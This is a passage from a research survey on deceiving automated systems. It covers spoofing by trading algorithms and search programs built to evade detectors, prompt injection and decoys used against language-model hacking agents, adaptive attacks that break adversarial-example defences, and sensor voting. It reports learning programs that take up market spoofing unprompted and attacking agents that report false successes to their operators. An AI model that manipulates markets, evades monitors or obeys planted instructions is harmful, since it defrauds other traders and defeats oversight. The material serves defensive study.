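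Fabre and Challet applied this to four days of orders, which the paper dates to 2022 in one place and 2024 in another. About 31% of orders worth at least 4,500 dollars were suspicious. These averaged about 25,000 dollars, compared with 16,000 for other large orders, and were placed almost twice as far from the best price. The price also moved further in the expected direction after them.

The 31% figure measures how often spoofing could have been profitable, not how often it happened. An investor who genuinely wants to buy a large amount may place the same kind of bid that would help a spoofer. Fabre and Challet argue that later price movements support their method, but the method selects orders predicted to move the price, so those movements are weak evidence of the traders' intentions.

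Bitcoin orders also affected the predicted price of ether, more clearly than ether orders affected bitcoin. A spoofer could therefore place false orders in one market and trade in the other. A regulator who watched only one market would see the false orders or the profitable trade, but not both.

An exchange can make spoofing harder by showing less of its order book. According to Tao and colleagues, the Korea Exchange stopped publishing the total number of shares on each side of the book in 2002 for this reason, though it also began to show orders at ten price levels instead of five. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) simulates an exchange that hides part of its book. The simulated spoofers could probe for the hidden orders, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains. Hiding orders also deprives honest programs of information.

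### Testing controls on automated traders

Brokers can reject suspicious orders before they reach the order book, or look for suspicious patterns afterwards. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, call the first control a gate and the second a detector, and tested both in a simulated market. They ran each session twice with the same random events, once with prices that responded to order imbalance and once with prices that did not. The difference in a trader's final wealth between the two runs is the amount it gained from the price response.

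One gate rejected any order larger than twice the number of shares normally available at the best price. A scripted spoofer got past it by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A stricter gate applied the same limit to the trader's total on each side of the book. The detector for split orders then raised no alerts, because it looked for totals of at least three times the normal quantity, which the stricter gate had already blocked. The lack of alerts was therefore not evidence about the trader's behaviour.

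A search program then tried 80 spoofing schedules against each gate and heavily penalized alerts. It found schedules that the detectors missed in every new simulated session. When there was no gate and prices responded strongly, the chosen schedule kept 81% of the scripted spoofer's gain.

The table shows the gain per session for the schedules the search chose. A gain of 1 means one price step on one lot, the simulation's unit of quantity. The last two columns use price responses estimated from real trading in Microsoft and Intel shares.

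| Control | Strong price response | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 9.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Limit on each order | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Total capped at twice the normal quantity | 6.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Total capped at the normal quantity | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The limit on each order seems to help the spoofer in two columns, probably because a search of 80 schedules missed better ones. With longer searches included, the looser cap reduced the best gain found by about 40% and the tighter one by about 60% to 67%. These comparisons are rough because Nandi and colleagues picked the best results after seeing the test scores. The looser cap had less effect when only orders near the best price affected prices.

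The tighter cap also hurt honest traders. It almost completely shut out two market makers that traded in large quantities, and a trader buying shares on a schedule filled 20 percentage points less of its order. The looser cap barely affected the scheduled trader. It cut the volume of one of the market makers by 31%, but didn't clearly reduce its profit.

Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector on examples of spoofing and honest trading. It caught all 2,400 test sessions with schedules from the search, but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker. It relied heavily on the fact that the spoofers always completed their real trades by accepting somebody else's offer, whereas the honest programs mostly waited for others to accept theirs. A spoofer that waited too might be harder to detect.

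Avoiding alerts reduced gains more when prices moved as they do in real markets. With the strong response and real Microsoft prices, a schedule designed for the calmer simulated market triggered alerts in 16 of 30 sessions. Searching for a new schedule on real prices cut this to 4 sessions, but the average gain fell from 9.7 to 2.7.

Even the successful schedules generally lost money, because trading quickly cost more than moving the price earned. Spoofing could still help someone who had to trade anyway. Some honest market makers gained more from the price response than the spoofers did, so a large gain is not evidence of manipulation.

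### Language models as traders

Nandi and colleagues also gave honest trading tasks to two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across 1,680 short sessions, neither triggered a spoofing alert. The only alerts came when a model accidentally traded with itself because a new order matched one of its older ones. Without gates, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

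The stricter gate prevented these trades but reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%. Most of Sonnet's rejected orders broke a rule against quoting at three or more prices on one side, which has little to do with self-trading. The reminder had no clear effect on how much Sonnet traded, but it made Haiku trade less without detectably reducing its already rare alerts.

When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design spoofing schedules that would evade the detectors, it refused in all 240 rounds. They note that they tested only one model with one set of instructions, and that its refusal doesn't limit what a person or a search program can find. The honest sessions also differ from Byrd's test because the models weren't being trained on profit, and that training is what led his learner to spoof.

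The simulated market has one stock and no adaptive rivals. The same team wrote the spoofers, the honest traders and the detectors. The real data on price responses come from five stocks on one day in 2012. They show that imbalance predicts price movements, but not that false orders cause them.

To check this, Nandi and colleagues ran tests in ABIDES, the simulator Byrd had used, placing orders they intended to cancel. Small orders near the best price moved that price about as much as the real data suggested, but orders six times as large moved it no further. If real markets behave the same way, the table overstates both the gains from large false orders and the benefit of a cap.

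### Rules that depend on intent

Byrd's learning program manipulated a simulated market without anyone telling it to. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) conclude from several such studies that automated spoofing arises often, whether or not anyone intends it. The evidence comes largely from simulations, some of them Byrd's own, so it doesn't show how often spoofing arises in real markets.

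Learning algorithms may also find ways to manipulate prices without cancelling orders. If small trades move the price more per share than large ones, a trader may be able to profit by buying in small steps and selling in one block. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) compares a learning algorithm with a conventional strategy in a market where price movements aren't proportional to trade size, and reports that learning algorithms can exploit such markets.

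The legal definition of spoofing fits these programs poorly because it requires an intent to cancel the order. Byrd's learner doesn't model what other traders believe and has only learned that certain actions make money in certain situations. Byrd notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, doesn't count reckless trading as spoofing, so a firm whose program learned to spoof by itself might not be breaking that rule. A firm that saw the pattern and kept the program running would probably find it harder to deny intent.

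Fines don't directly deter a learning program either, unless its designers include them in its reward. Tao and colleagues report that the learner in the 2015 model always chose a manipulative strategy unless the market added extra costs or fines. Real penalties can be large, such as JP Morgan's $920 million settlement in 2020, but they come years after the trades. They can still give a firm a reason to train its programs differently.

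Other rules avoid the problem by putting duties on the firm. US brokers must supervise their trading and check orders before they reach the market, and European rules require firms to test their trading algorithms. Nandi and colleagues note that the US rule on checking orders doesn't prescribe caps like the ones they tested. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require that firms use several recognisers during training, since a single one can miss too much.

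A regulator with access to a trading program could also test why it places false orders by retraining it in a simulated market where nobody reads the order book. If the program no longer learned to place large bids and cancel them, it had probably learned to do so before because the bids influenced other traders. Smith and colleagues proposed a similar test, varying a target's beliefs to see whether a deceiver's behaviour changes.

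## How are false signals used against AI agents that read text?

Unlike the trading programs in those simulations, which mostly read numbers, a language-model agent reads text, such as web pages, files, error messages and other agents' offers. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Suppose a criminal sets an agent the task of breaking into a company's network. The agent writes a command to list the files on a server, and the harness runs it and returns the list as text. This text is the agent's only view of the server, so a false password file can mislead it much as a rubber tank misleads a detector. Here the company is the deceiver and the agent is the observer.

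Text also gives the deceiver an option that a camera picture usually doesn't. A language model receives a single sequence of word fragments, $t_1$ to $t_n$, and calculates the probability of each possible next fragment:

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

When a criminal uses an AI agent against a company, the model reads a sequence of text that includes the criminal's instructions, the agent's earlier commands and everything the company's computers sent back. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has learned only from examples to treat instructions and data differently, and it sometimes fails to. A planted document can state something false, but it can also contain an instruction that the model follows as if it came from its operator. The second method, known as prompt injection, isn't possible with a physical decoy such as a rubber tank, which can't give a drone instructions.

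### How a decoy exposes a machine

Defenders have long set up honeypots, which are servers that no legitimate user needs, so anyone who logs in is probably an intruder. They also leave honeytokens, false passwords or keys that trigger an alarm when somebody uses them.

Hidden instructions can help show whether an intruder is a person, a simple script or a language-model agent. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) planted them in a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers, and timed the responses. A script can't understand such an instruction, and a person who follows it usually takes longer than a model does. In about three months on the public internet, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which 8 may have come from AI agents. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used planted instructions to disrupt attacking agents.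 They acknowledged that this would stop working once attackers could get models that resist prompt injection.

Developers have since trained models to reject planted instructions, and researchers from both projects have turned to decoys that work without such instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built false services that collect revealing information from visitors before giving them false credentials. One requires the visitor to write a short record of the change it is making. Models differ in their wording and in which details they include, so the defender can compare the record with samples from known models. The service also prompts the visitor to name the model it is running, and agents often answer truthfully.

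Some harnesses replace passwords with a placeholder before the model sees them. If an intruding agent then tries to log in with the placeholder, the defender learns how the agent's harness hides secrets.

These methods picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false model name, their writing still helped to identify them. But the program that analyses the writing always returns the closest match from its list of known models, so it would misidentify a new one.

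### False leads in files and web pages

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tried to stop an attacker's AI agents as well as detect them, mostly without prompt injection. They planted false software versions, passwords and reports of weaknesses in places such as log files and web-page comments, where an agent would read them but ordinary users wouldn't. An agent that follows every false lead can waste its whole attack on them.

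The team tested 4,233 altered pieces of text on three attacking agents, each run on four models from 2024. On average, the text had its intended effect 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. Adding prompt injection helped a few techniques but weakened most, often because the model identified the instruction as manipulation.

They then ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, using an agent called PentestGPT with the model GPT-4o. The agent attacked each machine three times with ten planted items and three times without. It never got into a machine with the planted items. It broke into only seven of the 11 without them, so the other four can't show whether the defence worked.

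Fixed decoys seem to distract newer models less. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried 13 of them on six models, and on average the decoys influenced fewer than one in five of an agent's steps. Their own system invents decoys during the attack. When the agent looks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that suits what the agent has been doing. A second program records everything already invented, so that a password in one file still matches the false database it belongs to.

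Researchers tested this system with four attacking models on 15 web applications. The agents directed about half of their actions at the decoys, and 89.5% of their claims to have finished the task were based on false evidence. No agent broke into a real application in three attempts.

The real weakness remained open during these attacks, so the defence depended on the agent choosing the bait, which doesn't always happen. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed false entry points beside a real one and cut the success rate of attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

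### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does not rely on the agent's preference. Before an attack, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 study a web application's source code, predict where an attacker will probe, and plan false pages and honeytokens. A simple router program then monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a decoy, uses a honeytoken or attacks a predicted weak point, the router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The copy has the same flaws as the original but contains a false secret.

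One attacker was Opus 4.8 itself. The other was ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real break-ins, here running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how many tasks each attacker succeeded on.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real application, no defence | Real application, with defence | Copy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
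| ARTEX, new tasks | 20 | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 defended ARTEX tasks in the second row produced no valid result, mostly because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool. The last row better tests whether the method generalises, since Roh and colleagues had developed their decoys on the other 40 tasks. Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but they were against the copy.

The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in less than half a minute. The planners named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. In six of the cases they missed, ARTEX had broken in when there was no defence. With the defence, it opened a decoy or attacked another predicted weak point before it found the flaw. An attacker that went straight to the flaw might have reached the real application.

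Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that only blocks suspicious visitors, so their results can't show whether moving an attacker protects the application better than blocking it. Moving the attacker can also mislead its operator. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across two versions of the defence. In 20 of those 30 runs it hadn't broken into anything, so its operator would have received a false report of success.

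### Decoys compared with repairs

A defender that knows about a flaw can also repair it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested what a decoy adds after a repair. A small language model with 4 billion parameters attacked each version of a mock records service 20 times.

In the first version, a web page leaked a real access key, and the agent stole the records every time. In the second, Ghifiardi removed the page, and every attempted theft failed. In the third, the page returned a false key, and the service cut off anyone who used it. Every attempt failed again, so the false key prevented no more thefts than removing the page did. But it exposed the attacker and got it cut off in 19 of the 20 sessions, whereas removing the page alone gave no warning.

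An earlier trial suggests that a decoy's position matters. Ghifiardi left the real key exposed and put decoys elsewhere on the service. A different model, with 9.7 billion parameters, ignored the decoys, took the real key and copied the records within six requests. The trial ran only one session for each of two sets of decoys, but it illustrates why a decoy may fail when a real target is easier to find. In the later test, the false key was where the agent expected a real one.

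Both models were far smaller than the leading ones in 2026, and a single mock service can't represent a company's network. Defenders also have to know about a flaw to repair it, while the router in Roh and colleagues' study could protect an application whose flaw the planners had missed.

### Do stronger agents recognise decoys?

An agent's knowledge of decoys may matter more than its model's capability. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested whether three open models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, could tell honeypots from real services. With ordinary instructions, the models identified 19% of 1,008 honeypots. When the instructions also explained the known signs of a honeypot, they identified 97%. The signs appeared about equally often in both tests, so the models given ordinary instructions usually had the evidence but didn't interpret it as deception. The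 models wrongly called a real service a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

Without the explanation, the best of the three models scored 26%. With it, that model scored 91%, and the other two scored 100%. However, all the honeypots came from three publicly available programs with known flaws in their disguise, so the explanation might not help against a decoy built for one company, such as a false password that looks like a real one.

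Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that suspicion was much more costly when the decoys had no obvious signs. They warned GPT-4o about their false leads, which cut the defence's success rate from 84% to 1%. But the agent then rejected 94% of harmless text as well, and an agent that trusts almost nothing can't carry out an attack. A combination of several detection methods was more balanced, rejecting 25% of harmless text and falling for 14% of the false leads. Even that rate adds up. If encounters are independent, the chance of falling for at least one of ten leads is

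$$1 - (1 - 0.142)^{10} \approx 78\%$$

These results come from a 2024 model. A newer model, Opus 4.8, never submitted a planted secret in the 80 defended runs of Roh and colleagues' study, whereas ARTEX often did. This may mean that stronger models are harder to fool, but the two attackers also had different harnesses and somewhat different instructions. Roh and colleagues told both to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

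An agent that recognises one decoy can still be fooled by another. In five runs, ARTEX called one planted item a decoy but reported another as genuine. In one of these runs, it realised that an administrator's password was false when the login failed, then reported a false key from the same file as genuine.

The security company Horizon3.ai also claims that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people. Its white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers. According to Roh and colleagues, it found that agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. The evidence comes from questionnaires, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject, so the finding is more a reason to test the effect in live attacks than proof of it.

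An agent may also gain little from recognising a decoy if the defender responds to the agent's actions. Roh and colleagues' router moves a visitor that attacks a predicted weak point, whether or not the visitor suspects a trap.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

Honeytokens give reliable alarms because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, but a legitimate AI agent may do so anyway. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still looked at the decoy page, used the false key it found there, and lost its access.

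Even rare mistakes of this kind can make most alarms false. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a service, 10 of them are hostile, and 95% of the hostile ones use a false key. If one legitimate agent in 10,000 also uses it, about 90% of the alarms are real. If one in 100 does, there are about 100 false alarms, and about 9% of all alarms are real. These rates are invented, and a single trial can't establish the true rate. Ghifiardi recommends responses the defender can easily reverse, such as cutting off a visitor for 15 minutes.

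Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms by sending an ordinary program to follow links on their protected applications. The router didn't move it to the copy in any of 117 runs. But the program didn't log in, search or upload files, which a customer's agent might do. If the router did move a legitimate agent, the agent would stay in the copy and might place an order that nobody receives.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, has used decoys on a much larger scale since March 2025. Its AI Labyrinth targets crawlers, programs that collect web pages, when they ignore a site's request not to crawl it. As the company explained in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), the tool leads these crawlers into linked pages written by AI to confuse them and waste their resources. If a crawler is collecting training text, false pages could also act as data poisoning.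 The feature is off by default, but even site owners who don't pay Cloudflare can switch it on.

Cloudflare chose decoys because when a site blocks a crawler, the operator learns it has been detected and changes its methods. The company counted more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, just under 1% of all the requests it saw. That count doesn't measure how well the decoys work.

The maze can also help to identify machines because, as a PC Gamer headline puts it, "No real human would go four links deep into a maze." But following the links shows only that a visitor is probably automated. The visitor could be an assistant looking something up for a customer whose business the site's owner may want, so the owner still needs other evidence to decide whether it is welcome.

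### False claims between buyers and sellers

Agents that buy and sell also have to read text from rivals who may benefit from misleading them. A spoofer in a financial market risks having somebody accept its false order. A seller that falsely describes its goods faces no such risk when it makes the claim, though it may later lose customers or be sued.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which researchers can test how agents trade under such conditions. In its experiments, as in the games with secret roles, some models were more susceptible to manipulation than others. Models also differed in how well they handled search results full of irrelevant material, and the gaps in performance widened as the market became more complex.

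A buying agent can protect itself by checking claims, but each check takes time or money. Suppose an agent would lose $100 by believing a false offer, and checking an offer costs $5. A check is worthwhile if the offer has more than a 5% chance of being false. A dishonest seller with many accounts could post 20 false offers that look better than the best honest one. The agent would spend $100 on checks before it reached the honest offer, as much as it would have lost by believing a false one.

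## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts?

A defence can stop every attack its designers tried and still fail against an adaptive attack, one built to get past the defence by someone who knows how it works. KataGo's retrained versions beat the original attacker but lost to new ones. Few general defences have survived adaptive attacks, and those that have stop a narrower range of attacks than their scores suggest.

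### Training on altered pictures

The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which engineers train the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the objective in roughly this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

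Here $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ its correct label, $x_i'$ an altered version of the picture, and $f_\theta$ the classifier with its adjustable numbers $\theta$. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change within the limit $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the engineers choose $\theta$ to keep the loss low despite that change.

Nobody can solve the attacker's part of the problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates the solution with projected gradient descent, usually in ten short steps per picture. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

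RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
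|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Highest-ranked model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Mixture of a robust network and an ordinary one | 95.2% | 69.7% |

The top model dates from 2024 and was still first in April 2026. It was trained with 300 million synthetic pictures, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. On a RobustBench task with 100 categories instead of ten, the best model classifies 75.2% of ordinary pictures correctly and 42.7% under attack.

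More data and larger models may not close the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too. Huang and colleagues instead trained classifiers to match the internal representations of an image generator that had learned to recover images from noise. They report consistent gains in both ordinary and robust accuracy on three image datasets.

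Robust accuracy is an average over pictures, which helps a deceiver that can pick its moment. At 73.7%, the classifier misreads about one attacked picture in four. If a deceiver can choose among ten independent pictures, perhaps by waiting for a favourable camera angle, the chance that the attack works on at least one is

$$1 - 0.737^{10} \approx 95\%$$

The scores also apply only to the kind of change used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. A classifier trained on faint changes across a whole image may still misread an image with a conspicuous patch. The paper also notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, which matters for the vision-language models that companies now sell.

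Adversarial training can even help the attacker. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models for *Defense That Attacks*, and argue that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models fool other models more often. A likely reason is that such a model has fewer blind spots of its own, so an attack on it has to use patterns that other classifiers also rely on. A deceiver without access to its enemy's classifier could therefore use adversarial training to build a better substitute on which to develop its attacks.

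### A guarantee against small changes

Adversarial training gives no proof that a better attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does, but only for small changes to the picture. The observer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose the most common answer, A, wins a share $p_A$ of the copies, and the runner-up, B, wins $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the answer can't change as long as the attacker's change to the picture is smaller than

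$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The formula measures the size of a change by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$R = 0.25 \times \big(1.28 - (-1.28)\big) \approx 0.64$$

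The proof works because an attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so any classifier's votes must be similar on both. In this example, a change of 0.32 can lower A's share from 90% to no less than 74%. At 0.64, the share could fall to 50%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A total change of 0.64 is very small when pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. On RobustBench, an attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps out of 255, which makes a total change of 1.74. Spread evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels square, a total change of 0.64 would alter each value by less than half a step.

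More noise would widen the radius, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 already obscures most of the detail in an image. The classifier then gives the same label to fewer of the noisy copies, which lowers $p_A$ and shrinks the radius again. Smoothing is also slow. Classifying 1,000 noisy copies of each frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would take 30,000 classifications a second.

Other methods prove robustness without using noise, but they usually make the model much less accurate. One such model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%, but it gets only 44.7% of ordinary pictures right.

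A repainted truck is far outside any of these limits. If the truck covers 4,000 pixels, it accounts for 12,000 colour values. Changing each by 0.3 makes a total change of

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{12{,}000} \approx 33$$

or about 50 times the radius in the example. The guarantee also concerns only whether the answer changes, not whether it was right to begin with. If the classifier already reads a truck under a net as "trees", smoothing can certify the wrong answer.

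### Guarantees against patches

A patch changes a few pixels a great deal, so patch certificates assume a limit on the area an attacker controls, not on the size of the change. In one approach, the observer cuts the picture into overlapping vertical strips, classifies each separately and takes a vote. The attacker can choose any pattern and position for the patch, but can corrupt only the strips that the patch touches.

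Consider a picture 224 pixels wide, with a strip 20 pixels wide starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 30 pixels wide touches at most

$$30 + 20 - 1 = 49$$

of the 224 strips. Each corrupted strip can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the patch can reduce a lead by at most 98 votes. If "truck" beats "trees" by 170 votes to 54, no patch of that width can reverse the result. If it wins by 160 to 64, one might.

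Each strip shows only part of the scene, so the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The observer also has to assume a maximum patch size in advance. Camouflage across a vehicle 100 pixels wide touches 119 strips and could shift a lead by 238 votes, two per strip, which is more than the 224 votes cast. This kind of certificate can therefore cover a poster on a wall or a sticker on a door, but not a vehicle painted from end to end.

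### Why detectors of altered pictures keep failing

An observer could try to detect altered pictures and refuse to label them, rather than try to label them correctly. Researchers have proposed many such detectors. Some check for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal numbers, and others are second classifiers trained on examples of attacks.

The trouble is that a detector also turns a picture into a score, so an attacker can fool it in the same way as the classifier. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss for the wrong label the attacker wants, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that keeps both low:

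$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; L_{\text{target}}(x + \delta) + \lambda\, D(x + \delta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. If a detector is added, the attacker must evade it as well as fool the classifier, but an undefended classifier has so many adversarial examples near each picture that some usually do both.

Other defences seem to work because they disrupt the attacker's calculation without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to one of eight levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack, which follows the gradient, stalls. An adaptive attacker ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, then includes it when checking the result. If the defence uses random numbers instead, the attacker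 averages the gradient over many random draws.

Defences have failed in these ways for about a decade. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, an early study by Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods. A later team found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on gradients that misled the attacker, and another team broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. Adversarial training held up better because it leaves the attacker's gradients usable and makes adversarial examples rarer.

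Four published defences on the RobustBench leaderboard classify about 90% of ordinary pictures correctly, but less than 2% under attack. A fifth scored 18.5% against the standard attacks and 7.4% after a more thorough search for successful attacks. One model near the top appeared to lead with 75.3%, but dropped to 73.1% under an attack adapted to its design. RobustBench generally excludes defences that rely on randomness when in use because, as Huang and colleagues explain, adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of resources.

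Developers seldom find the strongest attack against their own defence. The *RobustBench* paper reports that AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of almost every defence it was tried on. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that many tests still use faulty attack software or give attackers unequal amounts of computation, which can make a weak defence look strong.

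### AI agents that break defences

Breaking a published defence used to take an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents do it. According to the first version of the study (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team searched more than 600,000 papers for defences whose code still ran. They found 51 working programs from 46 papers and added 24 simplified defences from a training course.

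An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on ordinary ones. In the final results, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences from real papers. All the agents together broke 37% of those defences and 87% of the training exercises.

The other 63% of real defences aren't necessarily secure. In the first version, the best agent at attacking real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Carlini and colleagues recorded where it got stuck. Out of 51 defences, it got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Most of its failures happened before it attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library,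 because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

The agents also had some help from the researchers, who had divided the task into those four steps and given the agents tools to check their progress. General-purpose coding agents without this structure broke no defences. But the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and the models were from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much better at working with messy code, so 37% is probably too low for 2026.

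Later work on language models has had similar results. In *Claudini*, AI agents with access to more than 30 earlier attack methods devised stronger ones against defended models. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested automated attackers against language-model agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt, and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds, as they responded to the defender's replies. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

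The defenders in that test had no memory, so they treated the fifteenth attempt like the first. A defender that kept a record might notice the repeated probing and cut off the visitor. Defences outside the model can also help. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection with an inexpensive automated attack that adapts to each one. It found that some still gave protection, especially those built into the surrounding system. For example, the system might stop an agent from sending files to an address it found on a web page, so the attacker would have to get past a fixed rule as well as persuade the model.

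### Three sensors and a vote

RAND's team recommended combining sensors but didn't test the idea. The arithmetic in its favour assumes that the sensors fail independently. If a deceiver fools each of three sensors 30% of the time, and the observer believes any two that agree, the deceiver succeeds with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

If a system takes a majority vote of three sensors, and a deceiver fools each one independently 30% of the time, the deceiver succeeds in about 22% of encounters (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). The first term is the chance of fooling exactly two sensors, and the second is the chance of fooling all three. If a single cause, such as thick smoke, instead fools all three together 30% of the time, the vote gives no protection and the deceiver succeeds at that same rate. When half of the encounters are of each type, the rate is about 26%.

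Majority voting helps only if each sensor is right more often than not. A deceiver that fools each of three independent sensors 70% of the time fools the majority 78% of the time, so the observer would do better to rely on a single sensor.

The observer can also demand more or less agreement before it reports an object, and the best rule depends on what the deceiver is trying to do. With three independent sensors, each fooled 30% of the time, the success rates are:

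| Sensors that must report the object | Hiding a real vehicle succeeds | Showing a decoy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three | 65.7% | 2.7% |

An adaptive deceiver that learns the rule will choose the column in which it does better.

Real systems seldom take a simple vote among their sensors. Many use a camera to find an object and a lidar to measure where it is, so an attacker may be able to hide the object by deceiving either one. Cao and colleagues, who used false echoes to erase obstacles from lidar scans, tested their attack on three systems that combine a camera with a lidar. The systems' obstacle detection rates fell by 43% to 76%, although nobody had interfered with the camera. One of the systems, from the open-source driving program Autoware, failed when the attack removed every lidar point on the obstacle.

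### Checking against physics

A false signal can also contradict the laws of physics, even when it comes from the only sensor available. Sun and colleagues' check for false cars relies partly on the fact that laser light should not pass through the space a solid car would occupy. They also built a detector that learns such relations by first processing the scene from the sensor's viewpoint. The detector lowered their attack's success rate to 2.3%, while the check lowered it to 5.5%.

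Sun and colleagues argued that an attacker would struggle to get round physical laws, but the check relied partly on a limit of the attacker's hardware, which later equipment overcame. The check also examines only objects that the detector has reported, so it can't detect an attack that hides one. Cao and colleagues showed that their removal attack got past it, then proposed two checks of their own. One looks for a shadow in the lidar scan with no object to cast it. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised false alarms in 17.5% of cases where there was no attack. The other looks at the directions from which points have disappeared, and it caught every attack with false alarms in only 0.02% of cases.

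If those rates apply to each scan and a lidar makes ten scans a second, the shadow check would raise nearly two false alarms a second, and the other check about one every eight minutes. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable with the shadow check. The other check looks much more practical, but its score was measured on the attack it was designed to catch. The flooding attack that Sato and colleagues later developed scatters points instead of leaving a clean gap, and might not trigger it.

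Satellite signals can carry proof of their origin, as Galileo's do, but the appearance of a truck can't.

### Secrecy and randomness

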